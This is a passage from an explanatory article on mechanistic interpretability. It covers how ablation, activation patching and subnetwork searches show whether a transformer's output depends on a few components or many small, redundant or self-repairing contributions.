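# Diffuse decisions in neural networks: explaining outputs that no single component determines

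## What it means for a decision to be diffuse

A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, with connection strengths learned from examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a network produced a given output. Here, "decision" means only that the network gave one output and not another. Sometimes a few identifiable parts account for nearly all of the output, and the decision is localized. A decision is diffuse when many small contributions produce the output and no small set of them accounts for most of it.

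Most of the evidence comes from language models, which continue a text by predicting its next piece. Nearly all of them use an architecture called the transformer.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to examine, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small). Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of a transformer as a set of parts that all add to one shared stream.

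Attention heads and MLP blocks add vectors to the stream. An attention head brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per block in GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number.

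After the last layer, the model compares the stream with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, which is that token's score as the possible next token, and a further function converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum as one term for each head and each MLP block, plus a term for the input token.

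Logits have no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often work with the logit margin: the score of the chosen token minus the score of a rival. A margin of 3.0 makes the chosen token about twenty times as probable as the rival (e³ ≈ 20). The margin also splits into a sum,

m = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where cᵢ is what component i adds to the chosen token's score minus what it adds to the rival's. This sum records direct contributions only. If a head matters because an MLP block three layers later responds to it, the block gets the credit and the head may get none.

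### Taking parts out and swapping them

A component is any named part of a network, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or, in image networks, a convolutional filter. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that represents something, such as the subject of the sentence being plural. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A circuit is a small subnetwork that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour.

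To find out what a component does beyond its direct contribution, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation switches the component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Activation patching replaces the component's activity with its activity from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second to confirm that it answers "Rome". The experimenter then runs the second prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024)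 lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output. To measure it, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set everything outside the circuit to its average and record the remaining margin. They subtract the margin left when every component is ablated, then divide by the same difference for the intact model. If the intact margin is 3.0, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit alone gives 2.7, faithfulness is 0.9. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how the ablation was done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored a well-known GPT-2 circuit and found that the results changed with the type of ablation and with whether the experimenter ablated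 components or the connections between them.

### What "distributed" can mean

Researchers were debating whether brains and networks store information in particular places long before the transformer. In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' cortex and reported that their performance in mazes fell with the amount of tissue removed, largely regardless of its location. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and others proposed that a network stores a concept as a pattern over many units. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) calls the opposing idea, that single neurons correspond to single concepts, the local representation hypothesis. Paul Smolensky argued in 1986 that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to its individual neurons.

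Those debates mostly concerned storage, but whether a decision is diffuse depends on what produced the output. A concept stored across a thousand neurons may still determine an output by itself, so distributed storage doesn't imply a diffuse decision. The word "distributed" is used for at least four different situations, and only one of them is a diffuse decision in the sense used here.

A feature can be a single direction in activation space even if it involves every neuron in a layer a little. Ablating any one neuron then changes the output little, so the decision looks diffuse. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats this as a trivial sense of "distributed", since rotating the axes would turn the whole pattern into one number. (Olah focuses on two richer senses, composition, where separate features such as "green" and "square" combine to represent an object, and superposition,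 where a network represents more features than it has neurons.) Patching only the part of the activity that lies along the suspected direction tests whether the decision depends on a single variable. If the margin moves by the full amount, one variable was responsible. The patch has to be made well before the output, because in the final residual stream every contribution to the margin lies along the same line by construction, so a patch there would always succeed.

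A decision may be diffuse because several components can each do the same job. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers have found models with many independent clusters of components doing exactly the same thing. Removing one of these redundant copies changes almost nothing, even though removing all of them changes a great deal.

**Many small contributions add up.** Each component contributes its own share of the margin, regardless of what the others do. Removing two components lowers the margin by the sum of their shares, and removing a random tenth of a large group lowers it by roughly a tenth. This is a diffuse decision in the strict sense, and it resembles a polygenic trait, which many genetic variants each influence slightly.

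**Interaction.** Some effects exist only when parts work together. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. With three random binary inputs, knowing any two leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1, so no input alone has a share of the effect.

Removing parts singly and then in pairs distinguishes the last three cases. Suppose that removing components P and Q together lowers the margin by 2.0. If they are copies of one another, removing either alone barely changes the margin. If they contribute equally and independently, removing either lowers it by 1.0. If each is useless without the other, removing either lowers it by the full 2.0. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls non-additive effects the signature of redundancy, but parts that need each other also have non-additive effects. The separate effects sum to less than the joint effect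 if the parts are redundant, and to more if they need each other.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this comparison on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They sorted the connections in their circuits into OR gates (either input is enough), ADDER gates (inputs sum) and AND gates (all inputs are needed), then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the output shifted. Removing one connection had little effect at OR gates, about as much effect as removing two at AND gates, and clearly less effect than removing two at ADDER gates. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. The sorting compares two separately discovered circuits, so if one is much larger than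 the other, some ADDER connections are misclassified.

The sorting relies on patching in opposite directions, because each direction finds different parts of the model. Patching corrupted activity into a normal run finds parts the model cannot do without, so it misses backups. Patching normal activity into a corrupted run finds parts that are sufficient on their own, so it misses those that work only in combination with others.

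Partners of that kind occur in practice. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten attention heads involved in the same names task and tested all 1,024 combinations of present and ablated heads. With the other nine ablated, restoring the ninth head of layer 9 changed the margin by −0.05, so a researcher who tested heads only one at a time would have ruled it out. With the most favourable set of other heads present, restoring it added about 0.53.

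### Counting the contributors

Suppose a model chooses "are" over "is" by a margin of 3.0. Its components could produce that margin in different ways. In case A, one component contributes 2.8 and twenty others contribute 0.01 each. In case B, 300 components contribute 0.01 each. In case C, 650 components contribute +0.01 each and 350 contribute −0.01 each.

One way to put a number on the difference is the effective number of contributors:

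N = (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

If one component does everything, N is 1. If n components contribute equally in size, N is n.

| Case | Net margin | Sum of absolute contributions | Sum of squared contributions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.842 | about 1.15 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.03 | 300 |
| C | 3.0 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) calls this formula the "participation ratio", traces it to work by Bell and Dean in 1970, and uses it to measure how many dimensions a cloud of data points effectively fills. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies it to absolute values, as here, and finds that in one image generator fewer than 18 of the 1,152 entries in a control vector effectively carry its magnitude.

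N is a rough summary. If one component supplied 1.5 and another 150 supplied 0.01 each, N would be about 4, which describes neither the single large contribution nor the 150 small ones well. N also takes the contributions as given and doesn't show whether they are independent, so it is no substitute for removing components.

Real models look like case C, the awkward one. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) scored every neuron and attention channel (a single coordinate of a head's output) in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of a prediction. Changing only the denominator moved the median from 53 for the net sum to 11,974 for the sum of positive contributions and 23,971 for the sum of absolute values. In case C, the same three conventions give 270, 585 and 900.

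Oskin argues that the net figure is the right one, because the opposing contributions are a by-product of the network's routine internal processing and do not form a competing circuit. That may be so in these models, but the net count is 270 for both case B and case C, even though case C has 350 components pushing the other way. Removing those components raises the margin to 6.5. The effective number errs in the opposite direction, because it makes any decision with a lot of cancellation look diffuse. It seems safest to report both measures.

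### Unit, output and comparison

Cases A and B could be the same network. Case A's large component might be an MLP block. If 280 of its neurons supply 0.01 each, counting neurons instead of blocks raises the effective number from 1.15 to 300.

The choice of unit makes a large difference in practice. Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were about a hundred times smaller when they counted the activations of MLP neurons than when they counted the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) listed the top-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. When the units were heads and MLP blocks, components that recurred in at least half the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each list, though these coarse circuits were barely specific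 to their tasks. When the units were neurons, the median was 3.9%.

The result also depends on which output one measures. A component that favours plural verbs adds to the margin of "are" over "is" but perhaps nothing to that of "are" over "were". Raw logits are riskier to use than margins, because removing components shrinks the residual stream and the model's final rescaling step then inflates every logit at once. The chosen token's score can therefore go up even as its lead falls. On the released GPT-2, Oskin found that damage measured in raw logits could come out negative, so the study uses the margin.

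Last, a component's contribution is always measured relative to a baseline. Patching activations from "The parent" into "The parents" isolates grammatical number, so this method doesn't count a component that is equally active on both prompts, however much it contributes to English grammar in general. Ablating the component to zero does count it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the input could change the interpretation.

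Even the choice of ordinary examples can change the list of parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but a core shared by most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest, so two different lists of parts may describe the same computation.

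## What happens when parts are removed

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary. If the output breaks down without the part, the part was necessary for that input. If little changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the part may have done little or nothing, or it may have done a lot that something else can also do.

If ablating any single component of a network has a small effect, the decision may be diffuse, with the network adding up hundreds of small contributions, or it may rely on one or two large contributions that have backups.

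### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backups of this kind when they traced how GPT-2 small handles the names task (in the Mary and John example, the right answer is "Mary"). The right name's average margin over the wrong one is 3.56. The circuit they identified contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

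When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name. The researchers picked out the eight with the largest direct contributions after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The other four had behaved differently. For example, two attended equally to both names, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

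Finding every backup by brute force is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested only some subsets, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the two margins. The margins were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, most of the original margin of 3.56. The circuit had reproduced 87% of the full model's margin, so a good faithfulness score did not guarantee that the list of parts was complete.

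### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

One study compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the most likely next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when the experimenter removes the layer and lets all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also takes away whatever later layers build on it.

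Later layers were compensating. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was gone. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly added 1.0 would reduce the score by only about 0.3.

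Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

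Part of this "repair" is arithmetic, because the final rescaling step enlarges the remaining logits when a removal shrinks the residual stream. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, one head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing that head shrinks the stream by 2%. Rescaling raises the remaining 14.5 to about 14.8, so the logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rescaling affects the logit margin less. A margin of 3.0 that includes the same 0.5 falls to about 2.55, close to the expected 2.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

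Another part of the repair comes from lost cancellation. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often produced much of this effect, but that these neurons differed between prompts. In one test on Pythia-160M, a small research model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

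Cancellation is also common when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The size of the correction depended on the size of the contribution it corrected, so removing one layer also changes what the next one adds. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads in the names task.

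Of these mechanisms, only the backup heads are redundant in the sense used here. Rescaling and lost cancellation shrink the measured effect of removing a part even though no other part can do its job. Any of these mechanisms can make a decision that depends on a few heads look diffuse to a researcher who has only single-ablation results.

### Where facts sit and where edits work

Another way to test whether a layer stores a fact is to edit that layer. If the fact is stored there, editing that layer should be the best way to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

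To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of the prompt so that the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored the clean activity of a few MLP blocks at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden" for a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is.

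Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, the default choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked in almost every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little, at most 3.2 percentage points, when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

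Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an earlier attempt to locate truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. The earlier researchers trained a simple classifier on each attention head's activity and selected the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that the same method worked much less well at randomly chosen heads, which looks like good evidence that the 16 heads are special.

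They then replaced the fixed recipe with a search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Now the random sets often did just as well as the selected one. They next edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and editing any one of five of them worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model. None of the five had scored highly with the classifiers. So a successful edit shows that a location has enough influence to change the output, but the model may not have been using that location for that purpose before the edit.

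### Several paths to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how many layers a model needs to retrieve a fact when many layers could supply it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they took 2,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Much of the processing that leads from the name to "German" happens at the position of the name, where successive layers add information that later positions can read. The experiments intervene only at that position.

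Experimenters can find where this processing can stop by using an operation called *lock*, which copies the name's vector after a given layer into every later layer so that it no longer changes. The end point is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" under this operation. It was early on average, at layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, but for some facts it was as late as layer 15 or 20.

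A second operation, *isolate*, tests whether all the layers before the end point are necessary. The experimenter chooses some of them and feeds the name's embedding (its vector before any layer has processed it) into the first chosen layer. Each chosen layer passes its output directly to the next one. The omitted layers receive activity from a prompt with a different answer, for example one about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still outputs "German", the omitted layers were not necessary for processing Merkel's name.

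Testing every combination of layers would take too long, so Hochman and colleagues used a greedy search. Starting from the embedding, they found the longest jump that preserved the answer, then repeated this from each layer they reached until the name needed no further processing. In the Merkel example, the end point is layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves the answer, and from there the search can jump to layer 8.

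Nearly all the resulting paths involved several layers. Counting the embedding as a step, they averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, so no single layer was enough to retrieve the typical fact. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama, where the average path skipped 0.7 layers. The other two thirds of Llama's paths were unbroken runs of early layers, so the "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen much better.

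When the researchers reran the search and let it continue past the original end point, they found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, with the embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Average end point (layer) | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Average layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

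For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one also gave the right answer. A greedy search misses many combinations, so these figures are probably a lower bound on the number of paths.

The vector at the end of a path was not always enough by itself to produce the right answer. In one test, Hochman and colleagues gave that vector to all the later layers but filled the earlier ones with activity from the other prompt. Llama then stopped giving the right answer for 44.5% of its primary paths. In those cases, the model must also have used the name at intermediate stages when processing later words in the prompt. This could explain the editing results, since an edit may succeed by interfering with a step the model needs, whether or not the fact is stored there.

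These results are good evidence that a model can recall a fact by several routes, but weaker evidence that recall is diffuse in the strict sense. The layers on a path depend on one another, and one path can replace another, whereas a diffuse decision adds up many small contributions. (Evidence that recall does involve sums comes from studies of how separate mechanisms each add to the right answer's score.) The experiment also treats whole layers as units, so it cannot show whether the work inside a layer is concentrated or spread out. And a path counts as working if the right token still ranks first, even if that token has lost most of its margin.

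Hochman and colleagues also doubt whether the model uses the alternative paths in normal runs. The deeper layers may process the name only when an experimenter forces them to, and the paths could be leftovers from training. The location of the alternative paths also depends partly on the method. When the researchers filled the omitted layers with the most recent clean vector instead of activity from another prompt, Llama's primary paths hardly changed, but its alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9.

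### Parts that every task needs

Ablation can miss parts that matter. It can also pick out parts that matter for everything, which explain little about any particular decision. Li and Subramani, whose lists of top-scoring components came up in the discussion of units, checked for this second problem on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

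A task's circuit consisted of the units that recurred in at least half of its examples' lists, and *reuse* is the share of each list that those units make up. To test whether a circuit was particular to its task, Li and Subramani also calculated a *specificity gap*, which is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

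| Units | Median reuse | Specificity gap, setting units to zero | Specificity gap, setting units to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

Removing the circuit of heads and blocks for a different task did almost as much damage to a model's accuracy as removing the circuit for the task being tested. The circuits look convincing by the usual test because removing one reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and composition, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text.

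The size of the circuits explains some of this overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so a 10% circuit contains about 24 of them. The main scoring method ranked MLP blocks so highly that they filled between 20 and 24 of those places on average, depending on the task, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits built this way must therefore overlap heavily, and high reuse is almost guaranteed too.

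The circuits depended considerably on the scoring method. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effect of patching each unit without running a separate experiment for it. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an average index of 0.23. Under EAP-IG alone, circuits for different tasks had an index of 0.56. The preference for MLP blocks probably accounts for much of the second figure, but it is still a concern if circuits depend more on the scoring method than on the task. The contrast between coarse and fine units also held under RelP, where the gap was 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 for neurons.

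The low reuse of neurons does not show that each answer depends on a great many of them. Each example's list contains more than 20,000 neurons because its length was fixed in advance at 10%. Each answer might depend mostly on a handful near the top of the list, with a different handful for each example.

The names task shows how this can happen. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani looked more closely at Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. The model still got every answer right after they removed the 256 features that recurred across examples. But when they removed each example's own top 10% of features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that select the name change from one example to the next. Averaging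 over examples had filtered out the units that decided the answer.

Super weights are the extreme case of a part that every output depends on. In 2025 Yu and colleagues reported that removing one of a language model's billions of weights can ruin its output on any prompt. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that the weights Yu and colleagues had identified are critical in two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. It also found that removing the largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm, even though the largest weights in the Qwen model are bigger than those in OLMo-1B. Size alone therefore does not identify a super weight, and some models may not have one.

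Removing a super weight has a drastic effect, but it explains almost nothing about why the model chose "are" over "is", because the model then fails on singular and plural sentences alike. The choice has to come from components that behave differently on the two kinds of sentence, and those could still be one head or a thousand neurons.

### Activity outside the normal range

Ablating a component may also put the network in a state that no real text would produce. Because the network wasn't trained in such states, part of the measured effect may come from the unusual activity rather than from the loss of the component.

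Zero is an especially arbitrary replacement for a head's output because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Setting the output to zero removes that constant along with the information the head carried. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they instead used average outputs from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. These averages preserved the information that the head was handling a name but removed which name it was.

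Even so, no common replacement is neutral. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text shrank the residual stream on 91% of those tokens. Using its average output shrank the stream on 99% of them, and setting the output to zero shrank it on all of them. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token, although the head had been supporting that token. That head was in the last attention layer, and no later component in this model could respond to its removal, so the rescaling step must have caused the whole increase. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the rescaling factor at its original value.

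These precautions matter more for some findings than for others. Li and Subramani found the same contrast between coarse and fine units whether they replaced the removed units with zeros or averages. Hochman and colleagues' finding about the depth of alternative paths held up less well when the replacement values changed.

McGrath and colleagues raise a question about self-repair that a better replacement value would not settle: when one layer compensates for the loss of another, is the responsible component the layer that acted in the intact network or the one that compensated? If the aim is to explain the model's original answer, it should be the layer that acted in the intact network. But the ablation experiment measures a run in which the other layer has already compensated, so its result combines the effect of removing the first layer with the second layer's response.

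## How small a subnetwork can reproduce an output

Ablation removes part of a network and keeps the rest. Researchers can also do the reverse by keeping a small part, switching off the rest, and checking how closely the new output matches the original. If it matches closely, the part they kept was sufficient, whether or not the network also has backups for it. If the output gets steadily worse as researchers remove more connections, the decision may be diffuse.

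Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues ran this test on a large scale twice in 2026 and drew nearly opposite conclusions. *Sparse or Dense?* concluded in January that computation in language models is generally dense, but *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* reported pervasive sparsity in May.

### Masking connections and scoring the result

Kervadec and colleagues treat a model as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each token position, before and after each attention or MLP step. The edges into a node are the vectors that sum to it. An attention edge is one head's contribution from one position, an MLP edge is the output of a whole MLP block, and a residual edge carries the existing vector forward. For a 100-token text and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the graph has about 5 million edges, over 99% of which are attention edges.

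The experimenter keeps a fraction *s* of the edges, sets the others to zero and runs the model. The total variation distance then measures how far the new output is from the original:

δ(s) = ½ × Σ |P(v) − P̂ₛ(v)|

Here P(v) is the probability that the full model gives token v, P̂ₛ(v) is the probability that the subnetwork gives it, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

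Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The full model gives "are" 0.60, "were" 0.30 and "is" 0.10, and the subnetwork gives them 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The differences are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, so the total variation distance is half of their sum, or 0.20. This means the subnetwork puts a fifth of the total probability on "is" that the full model puts on "are" and "were". "Are" is still the most likely token, so the subnetwork would get a perfect score on a test that compared only the top token.

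A common alternative to total variation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two probabilities of each token as a ratio. It has no upper limit, and large relative errors on very unlikely tokens can dominate it. Kervadec and colleagues chose total variation because it depends mostly on the tokens the model could plausibly produce.

### Two estimates from one team

In the January study, the researchers tested 13 models. They kept every edge whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold to get larger subnetworks. In the May study, they tested 10 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 Wikipedia passages. They scored each edge by dividing its magnitude by the total magnitude of all the edges entering the same node. Starting from the output, they repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that connected to the subnetwork, until they reached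 a fixed budget.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How edges were chosen | Magnitude above a threshold | Share of the node's total input, searching back from the output |
| Edges that recovered the top token | About 30% (OLMo2-7B) | About 0.1% |
| Error as edges were added | Fell roughly in a straight line | Fell steeply up to about 1% of edges, then slowly |

With 1% of the edges, the May subnetworks recovered the most likely tokens, which together made up as much as 40 to 60% of the total probability. Going beyond 60% took about ten times as many edges, and each addition helped only slightly.

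Both studies set the omitted edges to zero, used total variation, and included OLMo2-7B, so none of these can explain the 300-fold difference. The spacing of the measurements explains some of the difference between the curves. The May study sampled 26 sizes, 17 of them at or below 1% of the graph, while the January study plotted error on an ordinary scale, where 1% is hard to tell from zero. But these differences do not explain why one study needed so many more edges to recover the top token.

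The most likely explanation is the way the researchers chose the edges. In the 100-token example, an attention step at the last position has 3,200 incoming attention edges, while an MLP step has two incoming edges, one from the MLP block and one residual. If scores are shares of a node's input, the total is split between two edges at an MLP step and among thousands at an attention step, so the search picks up MLP and residual edges early. A magnitude threshold doesn't favour MLP and residual edges in this way. It probably also selects more edges from later layers, because vectors in most transformers grow with depth. In the May study's 0.1% core, by contrast, about 80% of the edges came from the first half of the network.

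A single working subnetwork with 0.1% of the edges shows that the model did not need 30% of them. A failed attempt with 10% is weaker evidence, because the experimenter may only have chosen the wrong edges. The January figure therefore reflects the selection rule as much as the models.

Even the May figure is only an upper bound, because a better search might find much smaller subnetworks. The method adapts an earlier one, Information Flow Routes, which did badly when Arora and colleagues compared ways of finding circuits in Llama 3.1. They averaged how far faithfulness was from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. Information Flow Routes scored 0.59, random selection 0.74 and the best methods 0.08. Kervadec and colleagues changed the method's scoring rule, and their version did at least as well as the original in their own tests. Setting the omitted edges to zero, which has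 the drawbacks already described, may also inflate the number of edges needed.

But 0.1% of the edges is much more than 0.1% of the computation. The core consists of roughly 50% attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% MLP edges. In the 5-million-edge example, a core with this makeup would have 5,000 edges, including about 1,000 MLP edges. The whole graph has only about 3,200 MLP edges, one per token per layer, and each represents thousands of neurons. The "0.1%" core would therefore include nearly a third of all the MLP computation.

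The slow phase after 1% is the best candidate for diffuse computation in these experiments. Once a subnetwork has recovered the top 10% of the probability, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of edges by about the same factor. Kervadec and colleagues take this as a sign that many relatively independent paths add up to the rest of the distribution. The curve is consistent with that, but testing whether the paths are independent would require removing them both individually and together.

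Both studies found, despite the change of method, that some inputs need far more of the network than others and that different models tend to agree on which ones. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.48 in January and 0.52 in May. The models also needed more edges when they were less certain of the next token, but this correlation was weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.28 across models in January and from 0.04 to 0.37 in May. The measure itself may account for part of this correlation. If the full model gives one token a probability of 0.95, a subnetwork that finds this token has almost nothing else to match, but if the prediction is spread over a hundred tokens, the subnetwork has many more probabilities to get right.

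Reproducing rare words also took more edges in both studies. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that a very small subnetwork captures little more than how common each word is, which is often enough to predict a common word. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different search method and also found larger circuits for rarer tokens in their copying task. However, a shared core accounted for nearly all of the performance in that task, so a larger circuit does not always mean that the model needed the extra connections.

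### Circuits with a few hundred parts

The best evidence that a small circuit can reproduce an output comes from narrower tasks. Arora and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence templates, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their averages, and measured the margin between the two verb forms on 40 new pairs.

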